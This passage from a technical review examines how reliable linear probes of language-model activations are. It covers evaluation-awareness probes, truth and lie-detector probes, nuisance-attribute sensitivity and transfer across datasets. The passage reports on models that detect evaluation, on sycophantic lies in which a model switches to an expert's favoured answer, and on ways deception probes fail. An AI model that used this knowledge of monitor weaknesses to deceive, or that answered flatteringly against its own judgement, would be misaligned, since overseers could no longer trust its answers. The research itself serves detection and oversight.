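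Two other model families also showed both positive and negative correlations. The correlations ranged from −0.62 to +1.00 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to +1.00 across four sizes of OLMo-2. Positive correlations were more common in these families, at 67 per cent of the framing pairs for Qwen3 and 83 per cent for OLMo-2.

### New items and new framings

Researchers often check a direction by rebuilding it from different examples, but this check can miss how much the direction depends on the framings used in the prompts. In Noël's experiment, which covered ten models from four families, directions built with the same pair of framings from separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions built with different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

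The first number is so high because Noël put each task text in both an evaluation prompt and a deployment prompt, so the subtraction cancels most of the text's effect and leaves the effect of the framings. A direction built from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. In Manek's data, where the wording of the items varies, the equivalent figure was 0.138. Resampling can show that a researcher has used enough items, but it doesn't test the effect of framings that every item shares. Using 16 pairs of prompts, as in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, helps with this only to the extent that the pairs word the framing differently.

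Noël also found that all the framings shared 27.3 per cent of the variance in the directions, while 39.9 per cent was specific to the evaluation framing and 31.5 per cent to the deployment framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.27 between two directions with no framing in common, and about 0.6 to 0.7 between two that share one. Two independent researchers should therefore expect their directions to have a cosine somewhat below the average of 0.37.

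When Noël used only the last token, the cosine between directions from different framings was 0.35, so the difference did not arise just because the framings added many tokens to the average. But two probes with a low cosine can still rank inputs similarly if activations vary mostly along what their directions have in common. Comparisons that weight the directions by the covariance of the data account for this.

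### Dividing up the variance

Noël used generalizability theory to work out how much of a score is due to the model. Cronbach and colleagues developed it for psychological tests and described it in a 1972 book. The theory divides the variance in scores into parts that come from differences between models, framings and test items, and from interactions among these, such as a framing that raises one model's score and lowers another's.

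Suppose model A scores 0.20 with one framing and 0.10 with another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. Both models average 0.15, and so do both framings, so all the variance comes from the interaction between model and framing. A researcher who used only one framing would see one model score twice as high as the other. Adding test items would make those scores more precise, but the researcher would need a second framing to find out that the difference depends on the framing.

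Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance. The models' rankings under different framings were also almost unrelated. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are the same and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.066.

The theory also predicts how reliable a comparison of models would be with k framings and n blocks of test items:

reliability = M / (M + MF/k + MI/n + R/(kn)).

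Here M is the variance between models, MF is the interaction of model and framing, MI is the interaction of model and items, and R is the remainder. Reliability is 1 when differences in score reflect only differences between models.

If M is 1, Noël's results imply that MF is about 46 and MI about 3.4. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but leaves MF/k unchanged. With one framing and unlimited items, reliability is therefore 1/(1 + 46), or about 0.02, barely above the 0.018 that Noël calculates for one framing and the existing items. With unlimited framings and the study's four blocks of items, reliability rises to 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54.

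No number of framings could reach the common reliability target of 0.80 with these models and items. Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models differed as much as their published scores suggest. This assumption is generous, since the four models' published scores span 0.102, while their scores averaged over Noël's framings span 0.023. A stricter calculation, which treats evaluation and deployment framings separately, requires 56 evaluation framings.

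These numbers are imprecise because they depend on four models from one family. The model's share of the variance was 3.2 per cent in Qwen3 and 13.1 per cent in OLMo-2, where ten framings are needed according to Noël's equation. In all three families, the model-framing interaction was larger than the model-item interaction, although only about twice as large in OLMo-2.

Noël also wrote 12 versions of the procedure that all fitted its published description but differed in technical details, such as which layers to include and whether to count blank tokens. In an analysis that included these choices, they accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single source. At one point in the project, a different line-break code in the prompt file was enough to reverse the sign of a main result.

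### Directions without information about evaluation

A meaningless direction can score 0.2, because an AUROC of 0.3 counts as highly as one of 0.7 and the score comes from whichever layer does best. The task is also easy, since the prompts labelled as tests are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993.

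Noël therefore built control directions from Manek's data, a set of 204 questions, each with two different answer letters. Manek's direction is the average difference between the two versions of each question. For the controls, Noël reversed the sign of each difference at random, which removes the meaning of the labels but keeps the prompts and the rest of the method. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to directions not trained on the test labels.

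The controls reached between 70 and 116 per cent of the published scores on four Qwen2.5 models. For the largest model, the published score was 0.190, while the controls averaged 0.220 with the instruction in the system message and 0.203 with it in the user's message. One model's published score was at least two standard deviations above the controls with the system message, and two others' were with the user's message, but no model's was with both. The models may still represent evaluation, but these scores are weak evidence that they do.

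The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up better. Subtracting the advantage of choosing the best layer lowered their correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561. This is a weaker test than the one applied to Manek's scores, because Noël could not use the random-sign control on the 15 models in that study.

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tried to remove the link between evaluation and format by changing the training data. The first probe, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. It classified 94.5 per cent of chat requests as evaluations after a language model had rewritten them in a benchmark format, but it classified none of the conversational prompts from an evaluation dataset as evaluations. Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations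 of format and purpose. This probe misclassified 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and classified all the conversational evaluation prompts correctly.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned to recognise evaluation, but it could instead have learned to recognise the sources of the prompts, because one model had rewritten all the benchmark-style requests and the conversational evaluation prompts all came from one dataset. Neither probe classified any prompts from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and AdvBench as evaluations, which suggests that the second probe still recognised only a narrow range of evaluations.

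### Were the framings too diverse?

Each choice's share of the variance depends on how widely the researcher varies it. If Noël had written unusually different framings, they would account for an unusually large share. Noël responds that the correlations that Chaudhary and colleagues and Manek published both fall within the range from the 36 framing pairs, and that each used a single choice of prompt.

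This answer is weak, because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 would contain almost any pair of correlations. The published studies also used different models from Noël's main experiment, so the prompts may not be why those studies disagree. A better defence is that the three deployment framings in the table all describe ordinary uses of a language model, and changing from one to another reversed the trend. Noël acknowledges that the size of the framing effect is specific to this set of framings. Asking several researchers to write framings independently would give a fairer estimate.

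Research on deception probes has found a similarly large effect of prompts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe had to tell whether an honest or a deceptive instruction preceded the same factual statement. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the factual statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 per cent. The study tried only three layers in the Gemma model, so the layer's share might have been larger with more.

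Natarajan and colleagues suggest that prompts matter so much because deception may not be a single property. The default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although this figure is optimistic because they made the choice after seeing the results. On one dataset where models lie under pressure, instructions about that kind of dishonesty raised AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Noël's framings may also have picked out different properties, since a model could represent being watched separately from taking a benchmark. In that case, averaging over framings would give a more reliable score for a mixture of properties, and researchers interested in only one of those properties would do better to define it more narrowly.

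### Changing what counts as true

Labels can be as open to choice as prompts. For example, anyone training a truth probe must decide how to label statements about fictional or invented things. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this decision matters. Its method, P-StaT (Perturbation Stability of Truth), first trains a probe to separate true statements from everything else. The second group contains false statements, fictional ones such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", synthetic ones with made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and noise, which is random activations with a similar distribution to the real ones.

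They then moved one of these types of statement into the true group, retrained the probe, and ran both probes on the same held-out true statements. A retraction is a true statement that the first probe classified as true and the second as not true. The activations stay the same, so every retraction comes from the change in the probe.

An early version of the study covered 16 models, and a later one covered 21. Both versions used sAwMIL, a linear probe trained on the activations of individual tokens, and repeated the test with a difference-of-means probe. The table gives retractions as a percentage of all held-out true statements.

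| Probe | Models | Newly counted as true | Cities | Medicines | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | 16 | Synthetic | 2.1 | 4.5 | 32.7 |
| sAwMIL | 16 | Fictional | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| sAwMIL | 16 | Noise | 1.8 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| sAwMIL | 21 | Synthetic | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| sAwMIL | 21 | Fictional | 2.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| sAwMIL | 21 | Noise | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Difference of means | 16 | Synthetic | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
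| Difference of means | 16 | Fictional | 23.8 | 46.7 | 16.8 |
| Difference of means | 16 | Noise | 1.2 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| Difference of means | 21 | Synthetic | 7.1 | 5.2 | 12.3 |
| Difference of means | 21 | Fictional | 4.8 | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Difference of means | 21 | Noise | 32.2 | 48.9 | 73.3 |

In the early version, counting synthetic statements as true had by far the largest effect on the sAwMIL probes. On word definitions, the share of true statements they accepted fell from 70 to 45 per cent. In total, 40.6 per cent of the verdicts on definitions changed in one direction or the other, compared with 12.2 per cent for medicines and 4.9 per cent for cities. Dies and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity, since models have probably read about Bikini Bottom but not about Norminsk.

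The later results support this explanation much less. With 21 models, synthetic statements caused about as many retractions as noise did for medicines and definitions, and fewer for cities. The later version also added a second set of synthetic statements, which kept the label "not true" when the first set's label changed to "true". Either this addition or the change of models could explain the difference.

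The fitting method also mattered. With difference of means, fictional statements caused the most retractions in the early version, and noise did in the later one. Dies and colleagues regard this as a fault of the difference-of-means probe, which depends heavily on the average of each group. Suppose true statements have activations of (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and fictional ones (0, 10), with nine true and nine false statements for every fictional one. Moving the fictional statements from the group with the false statements to the group with the true ones changes the probe's direction from (1.9, −1) to (1.9, 1), a rotation of about 56 degrees, even though the activations are unchanged. A retraction rate therefore depends on the fitting method as well as on how the model represents the statements.

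In a test without probes, Dies and colleagues listed up to 100 synthetic or fictional statements in the prompt, then asked the models whether a new statement was correct. In the 16-model version, with synthetic statements in the prompt, the models stopped calling 36.3 per cent of the true city statements correct, along with 27.1 per cent of the medical ones and 21.4 per cent of the definitions. The models' answers were least stable for cities, where the retrained sAwMIL probes had been most stable.

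## Editing one attribute at a time to see what a probe tracks

Researchers can find out which attributes of a text affect a probe's score by keeping the probe fixed and editing one attribute at a time. Retraining the probe with different labels instead shows how much it depends on its builder's choices. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) used one-attribute edits to test probes trained on data where the target property was correlated with a nuisance attribute.

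Klein starts with two scores, T and T + αN, where the target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1 and α is a number between 0 and 1. With T + αN, every positive example scores at least 1 and every negative one at most α. Both scores therefore rank all the positives above all the negatives and have an AUROC of 1, but changing N while holding T fixed changes only T + αN.

Psychologists would call this a problem of construct validity, or whether a score measures what its users think it measures. Part of the evidence for validity is discriminant, meaning it shows that the test does not measure a different trait. Scores on tests of two related traits may correlate, but among people with the same level of the first trait, scores on the first test should not depend on the second trait. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar tests for social scientists who use embeddings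 to measure things like novelty or bias, because embeddings also reflect topic, style and authorship.

### Why a probe would use the nuisance at all

Researchers had long argued that a probe will use a correlated attribute if this makes it more accurate. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use N even when T alone is enough for a perfect ranking. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training runs long enough.

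Suppose each activation has two numbers, one for the target and one for the nuisance. The positive examples are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and the negative ones are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the target number classifies all four correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both numbers equally also classifies them correctly, but with a larger margin of √2 (about 1.41), so training selects it. If an edit changes (1, 1) to (1, −1), the equal-weight probe's score falls from 2 to 0, which is on the threshold. Training selects this probe even though the nuisance agrees with the label only on the two examples nearest the target-only probe's boundary.

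### Leakage, conflict and nuisance sensitivity

Klein trained probes on data in which the nuisance matched the target in 50, 70 or 90 per cent of examples, and used three measures besides ordinary AUROC.

Leakage is how well the score separates the two values of the nuisance among examples with the same target label. Klein computes the AUROC for the nuisance within each target class, takes its distance from 0.5, and averages the two distances. Conflict is the AUROC for the target on only the examples where target and nuisance differ, which reverse the training correlation. Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in score after editing only the nuisance, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. It is positive if the score moves in the direction expected from the training correlation. A value of 1 means that editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing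 the target class would.

The measures can disagree, as three artificial scores show when target and nuisance match in 90 per cent of examples:

| Score | AUROC | Leakage | Conflict | Nuisance sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.6N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| T + 1.2N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

The score T + 1.2N gets every conflicting pair wrong, but its AUROC is still 0.99 because only 1 per cent of pairs (0.1 × 0.1) contain two conflicting examples. The conflict measure does not detect the nuisance in T + 0.6N, although in real data, where scores are noisy, even a small nuisance component can lower the measure. The score −N would also get a perfect result, since N is always the opposite of T in conflicting examples. Klein therefore treats conflict as a stress test, not a measure of validity.

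Leakage and conflict require labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) provides some theory for testing without edits. It derives conditions that a predictor must meet on unedited data if editing an irrelevant attribute never changes its output. A predictor that meets them may still change its output under such edits, and a method designed for one causal structure may work badly under another.

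### The edits

Klein used three collections of text. CEBaB contains restaurant reviews and versions of them edited by people. The target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was their opinion of the food. BiasBios contains short biographies, and the probes had to distinguish surgeons from nurses. A language model edited the person's gender by changing only pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon product reviews, the target was negative sentiment, and Klein tested two nuisances separately. One was negation, which an edit could remove by changing "doesn't work" to "fails". The other was the first person, which an edit could add by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

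Two language models judged each pair of texts without being told which one was edited or what should have changed. For the restaurant reviews and biographies, Klein kept an edit only if both judges found that the nuisance had changed, the target had not, and the text was no less fluent and had no other major change in meaning. For Amazon, Klein checked the nuisance with a word list, and the judges also had to find the opinion equally strong. Both judges accepted 93 per cent of the gender edits but only 41 per cent of the food edits, which left 86 pairs.

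As a control, Klein made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms and left both attributes unchanged. These edits show how much a score moves when only the wording changes.

Klein averaged the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B over all tokens at each of seven layers. Klein then fitted ten standard probes per layer: one difference-of-means probe, five logistic regressions with different penalties, and four versions of partial least squares, which builds a direction from a few components that vary with the labels. This gave 70 probes for each model and setting, each fitted on three samples of 2,000 texts.

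### Equally accurate probes, different sensitivity

The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes trained with 90 per cent agreement whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
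| Negative review | First person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Suppose reviews with good service score +1 on average, reviews with bad service score −1, and the probe's sensitivity to food is 0.7. Reviews that praise both service and food would then score about 1.7 on average, and those that praise the service but criticize the food would score about 0.3. The probe would still classify the average review of each kind correctly, but many reviews with good service and bad food would score below zero.

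Editing the target attribute did not show which probes were better. On CEBaB, rewriting the opinion of the service moved the scores of all the most accurate probes by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, regardless of how sensitive they were to the opinion of the food.

Accuracy did not reliably predict nuisance sensitivity either. Among probes within 0.05 of the best AUROC, the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across the eight combinations of model and setting. The more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive in five combinations, but more sensitive for gender in Gemma. Many of the 70 probes differ only in a penalty or a number of components, so the correlations rest on fewer independent cases than the number of probes implies.

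The two Amazon nuisances, negation and the first person, help to show where the sensitivity comes from. In the original reviews, negation appears in 64 per cent of negative reviews and 30 per cent of positive ones, while the first person is about equally common in both. After training on data with the same artificial correlation, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. Probes that relied mainly on natural associations should have been more sensitive to negation. Klein concludes that sensitivity depends on the correlation in the probe's training data, not the one in ordinary text.

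### What generic rewording would miss

The placebo edits moved scores by a median of 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap. Klein did not calculate flip rates, but shifts this small would rarely change a probe's answer, so these probes would have passed a stability test that used only synonyms. Training a probe to ignore synonyms would not help much, because synonym swaps leave the opinion of the food and the surgeon's gender unchanged.

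The comparison is weakest for CEBaB because people rewrote whole remarks about the food, while the placebo edits changed much less text. Some of the difference for CEBaB must come from the size of the edits. The gender edits changed only names and gendered words, so their larger effect is harder to explain by edit size.

Editing only the nuisance attribute is a label-preserving augmentation. A flip rate could therefore detect a probe's reliance on gender if the augmented texts changed gender. It can detect a wrongly learned attribute only if the augmentation varies that attribute.

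Image probes show the same problem. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet-50 to detect 148 kinds of object. On a scale where 1 is perfectly robust, the standard probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 when the images were mirrored, greyscale or noisy. When they replaced the backgrounds with random ones, accuracy fell from 83 to 55 per cent, barely above chance. Artificial backgrounds may confuse the network in other ways, but a further experiment also suggests that the probes rely on the background. The researchers collected images without horses that a horse probe had wrongly accepted, then trained a new probe to detect those images. Across all the objects, probes built this way had never seen their object in training, yet they were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for ordinary probes.

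The robustness scores can be high even when a probe fails. They equal 1 minus the average absolute cosine between the probe's direction and the change in activation. In a space of 100,000 dimensions, roughly the size of these activations, a random direction would score about 0.997. The probes still scored 0.94 under the background changes that ruined their accuracy. Dividing the shift by the gap between classes, as Klein does, makes it easier to tell whether the shift matters.

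Researchers can also make the opposite edit, removing the target and keeping everything else. *False Sense of Security* changed harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one benchmark, a probe's performance on the rewritten requests fell to 8 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to the probe's reliance on sentence patterns.

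### Decorrelating the training data

The most direct remedy is to train on data in which the nuisance attribute does not predict the target. When the two agreed in 50 per cent of training examples, the sensitivity of Klein's best probes was within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and the first person. For food, it was still 0.02 to 0.28 in Qwen.

The highest AUROC fell from 0.966 to 0.924 for Qwen on CEBaB, and by at most 0.011 in either model on the other collections. These figures overstate the loss, because Klein tested each probe on data with the same correlation as its training set. A probe can raise its AUROC on such data by using the nuisance, so part of the fall comes from losing that advantage.

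A signed average near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions. On CEBaB, the median signed sensitivity in Qwen was 0.07, but the median absolute change was 0.25. One reason for these shifts is that the directions for service and food overlap, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83. Suppose the two directions have the same length and a cosine of 0.7. A difference-of-means probe trained on data where service and food are uncorrelated would point along the service direction, but changing the food would still move its score by 0.7 of the class gap. Logistic regression can tilt away from the food direction, and on CEBaB the overlap affected it much less.

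It is hard to say how much correlation between attributes is safe. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained probes for sentiment, topic, tense and voice on sentences in which they controlled the correlation between two of these attributes. The probes' scores tracked the correct labels equally well until the correlation reached about 0.5. But a score can track its label while also responding to something else. At Klein's 70 per cent agreement, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4, the most accurate Qwen probes already had a sensitivity to food of 0.15 to 0.54.

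Decorrelation has worked for truth probes too. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suspected that such probes detected whether a model followed instructions. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the activations for "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is false but follows it. On questions like this, all but one of the earlier probes they tested had an AUROC below 0.4. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked role-playing models' answers largely backwards.

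They then trained a linear probe on simple facts and on questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. Its AUROC on the bracket test was 1.000, which is unsurprising because the added questions were meant to break the link between truth and compliance. More usefully, the probe reached 0.976 on true and false answers that followed the same prompt to play a character such as a flat-earther, compared with 0.901 for the next best probe.

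### Erasing the nuisance

When researchers cannot balance the data, they can remove the nuisance from the activations before fitting the probe. *LEACE* (2023) describes a widely used method that uses labelled examples to learn what to remove and can then process new examples without labels. But if the target and nuisance are correlated, removing the overall difference between the nuisance groups also removes part of the target.

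To see why, suppose an activation contains only a target T and a nuisance N, each +1 or −1, which agree in 90 per cent of examples. The average of T is 0.8 when N is +1 and −0.8 when N is −1, so the two nuisance groups differ by (1.6, 2) in (T, N), which includes a large target component. Removing that direction leaves only a score proportional to T − 0.8N. When T and N agree, as they usually do, this score is only 0.2 or −0.2, and N now has a negative weight. But among examples with the same value of T, the nuisance groups differ by (0, 2), and removing that difference leaves T intact.

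He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, compared the two approaches on chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. Before erasure, a linear probe for collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.907. Erasing the overall difference lowered it to 0.731 and made treated cases harder to detect than untreated ones. Erasing the difference within each diagnosis lowered it only to 0.865. On pairs of facial attributes with little correlation, the choice of approach made almost no difference.

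Klein also erased the differences within each target class. For Qwen, this lowered logistic regression's sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07 and to the first person from 0.17 to 0.07, while AUROC stayed equivalent. Sensitivity to food fell from 0.83 to 0.34, but in that case the difference in AUROC was too uncertain to establish equivalence.

Some sensitivity probably remains because the direction to erase is hard to estimate. In a sample of 2,000 texts with 90 per cent agreement, each of the two conflicting groups has only 100 texts. He and colleagues had about 100 images with a tube but no collapsed lung, and their erasure worked only approximately on new images.

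Erasing more directions can also remove features the classifier needs. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that repeatedly trains a probe for the nuisance and removes the probe's direction. They applied it to classifiers that did not use the nuisance, so it should have changed nothing. But each nuisance probe also used target features, and on one language task the classifier's accuracy fell to chance whenever the correlation between nuisance and target was above zero.

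### Choosing a probe on conflicting examples

Klein also tested whether a better way of choosing among trained probes would help. The usual method is to pick the probe with the highest AUROC on a development set, and the alternative is to pick the one with the highest conflict AUROC. The table gives the nuisance sensitivity of the chosen Qwen probes, with the change in test AUROC in brackets.

| Nuisance | Highest AUROC | Highest conflict | Highest conflict, erased probes included |
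|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.54 (−0.012) | 0.34 (−0.007) |
| Gender | 0.22 | 0.13 (−0.001) | 0.03 (−0.002) |
| First person | 0.17 | 0.11 (−0.002) | 0.07 (−0.002) |
| Negation | 0.04 | 0.04 (0.000) | 0.00 (0.000) |

Selection lowered performance by at most 0.020 in any training sample, but on its own it left most of the sensitivity to food. Choosing the probe with the lowest leakage from among the most accurate ones was less reliable and raised the sensitivity to negation from 0.04 to 0.07.

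Selection by conflict can lower AUROC much more when the nuisance is a strong clue and the target is hard to read. In an additional test, Klein used online comments, with toxicity as the target and mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance. For Qwen probes that read only the last token, selection by conflict cut nuisance sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered AUROC by 0.156.

### Imperfect edits and unnamed attributes

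It was also hard to change only one attribute in the comments. Both judges accepted only 13 per cent of the edits that replaced Muslim or LGBTQ terms with Christian or straight ones, mostly because the swap changed what the comment claimed about the group. Klein therefore left this test out of the main results.

Klein checked the judges on CEBaB, where people had labelled the opinions in both versions of each review. By those labels, 94 per cent of the accepted edits were correct, but the judges rejected half of all correct edits. On Amazon, two other language models read a sample of accepted negation edits and marked 12 to 22 per cent as wrong, often because the opinion had become weaker. On CEBaB, the choice of filter changed the size of the effect but hardly changed the ranking of the probes. The most accurate Qwen probes had a sensitivity of 0.61 to 1.15 on all the human edits and 0.46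 to 0.89 on the accepted ones.

The study covers linear probes on two models, with seven and nine billion parameters, so larger models and non-linear probes might behave differently. It also tests one specified nuisance attribute at a time, so a probe unaffected by gender may still respond to a biography's length or a hospital's name.

von Klinski and colleagues found a case of this kind. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that reads the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on their tests for three named confounders: how likely the answer was, what a character believed, and whether the answer followed instructions. On true and false answers given after the same role-play prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. Something else had reversed its ranking, and none of the three tests had been designed to vary it.

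## Transfer to other datasets, and what predicts it

Testing a probe on a new dataset without retraining it can expose reliance on attributes that nobody thought to edit, because the new dataset differs from the training data in many ways at once. This also means that a low score does not show which attribute is responsible. The probe may still score well if both datasets share the attribute it relies on.

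### Transfer matrices and recovered accuracy

Researchers usually arrange the results in a matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The diagonal contains the in-distribution scores. The matrix need not be symmetric, because a probe trained on dataset A may work on B even if a probe trained on B fails on A.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024), a post on Llama-2-13b-chat, built an early matrix of this kind. It fitted about 1,500 probes by combining 18 datasets, eight fitting methods and ten layers, and tested each probe on every dataset. The datasets ranged from film reviews and news topics to statements about cities.

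Some datasets are harder than others, so the post measures recovered accuracy, which is the transferred probe's accuracy divided by that of the best probe trained on the target dataset. If the transferred probe scores 75 per cent and the best probe scores 90 per cent, the recovered accuracy is 83 per cent. In the middle and later layers, 36 per cent of probes recovered more than 80 per cent on average. A difference-of-means probe trained on a topic classification dataset did best, recovering 92.8 per cent.

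This measure can make weak probes look good, because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right. If the best probe on a dataset is 60 per cent accurate, guessing recovers 83 per cent of that accuracy. A commenter raised a similar concern, and the author replied that the best accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the post. Subtracting chance accuracy from both accuracies fixes the problem. In the first example, the probe would then recover (75 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 62.5 per cent.

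The results also depended on prompt format. The datasets came from three earlier papers, each with its own prompt style, and those from the same paper clustered together in the transfer matrix. LDA probes transferred clearly worse than the others, which supports Marks and Tegmark's decision to use the plain difference of means on new datasets.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes transfer between different kinds of truth. They collected statements that were true or false by definition, empirically, logically, ethically, or within a work of fiction. They also used three existing deception datasets and built two new ones. Most of their probes failed on the two new datasets.

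The first new dataset contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B a science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured one answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest examples, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

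In the second, called expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so it counts as the lie. A probe for literal truth should rank these examples almost exactly backwards.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two new lying datasets. On the expectation-inverted data, a pure detector of literal truth would score lower than this, and a useful lie detector would score higher. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it ranked them partly in reverse.

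A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because training on one dataset may not find it.

Suppose, for example, that an activation contains three numbers. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in both of two domains. The second is +3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in domain A, but in domain B it is noise with a standard deviation of 3. The third is the same as the second with the domains swapped. A difference-of-means probe trained on A gives the second number three times the weight of the first, and its AUROC on B is only 0.56. A probe that used only the first number would be perfect in both domains, and training on both would push the probe toward that number.

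The joint probe could have succeeded by adding up several directions that each work in one domain, rather than by finding a single direction that works across domains. Each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 numbers, which is enough to make this possible, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be such combinations. Leaving a whole domain out of the joint training would be a stricter test. Ying and colleagues recommend training detectors on data that are as varied as possible, but warn that a new kind of deception could still evade them.

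Domain-specific directions exist alongside any general ones. When Ying and colleagues removed the directions that worked across domains and trained new probes on what remained, the new probes were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere. In another experiment, they used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but transferred well to some domains and failed on others. They therefore propose a spectrum, with some directions shared by all domains, some by a few, and some found in only one.

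Some of the separation between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods seems to arise when a base model becomes a chat model. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. Two pairs of Qwen models showed a similar difference in the alignment of the probe directions, but only when the probes had a stronger penalty on large weights.

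### General directions and steering

A direction that transfers well may have little effect on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then added a multiple of a truth direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

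The domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, so the correct answer became about 5 per cent more probable relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, so the correct answer became about 7 per cent less probable relative to the wrong one, although both answers became more probable.

These effects are small, and the choice of questions favoured the specific directions, because most of them came from factual datasets while the general direction also had to cover sycophancy. The sycophancy direction lowered the log ratio even more than the general one did. The results show that a direction from a related domain can steer factual answers better than a general one, but the general direction might do better on a wider range of tasks.

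### Comparing directions by their scores

The ordinary cosine between two probe directions predicts transfer poorly. Ying and colleagues found that probes for definitional and empirical truth transferred almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, although the cosine between most pairs of probe directions was close to zero. Activations vary mainly along a small number of directions, fewer than 100 in this case. The cosine gives equal weight to the thousands of other directions, which hardly affect the scores.

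Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) corrects for this. For two probes with weights u and v,

MCS = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and uᵀΣu and vᵀΣv are the variances of the scores. MCS is therefore simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data.

Suppose u is (1, 1) and v is (1, −1), so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first number in the activations has variance 9, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the MCS is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. The probes give the second number opposite weights, but most of the variation in their scores comes from the first, which they weight equally.

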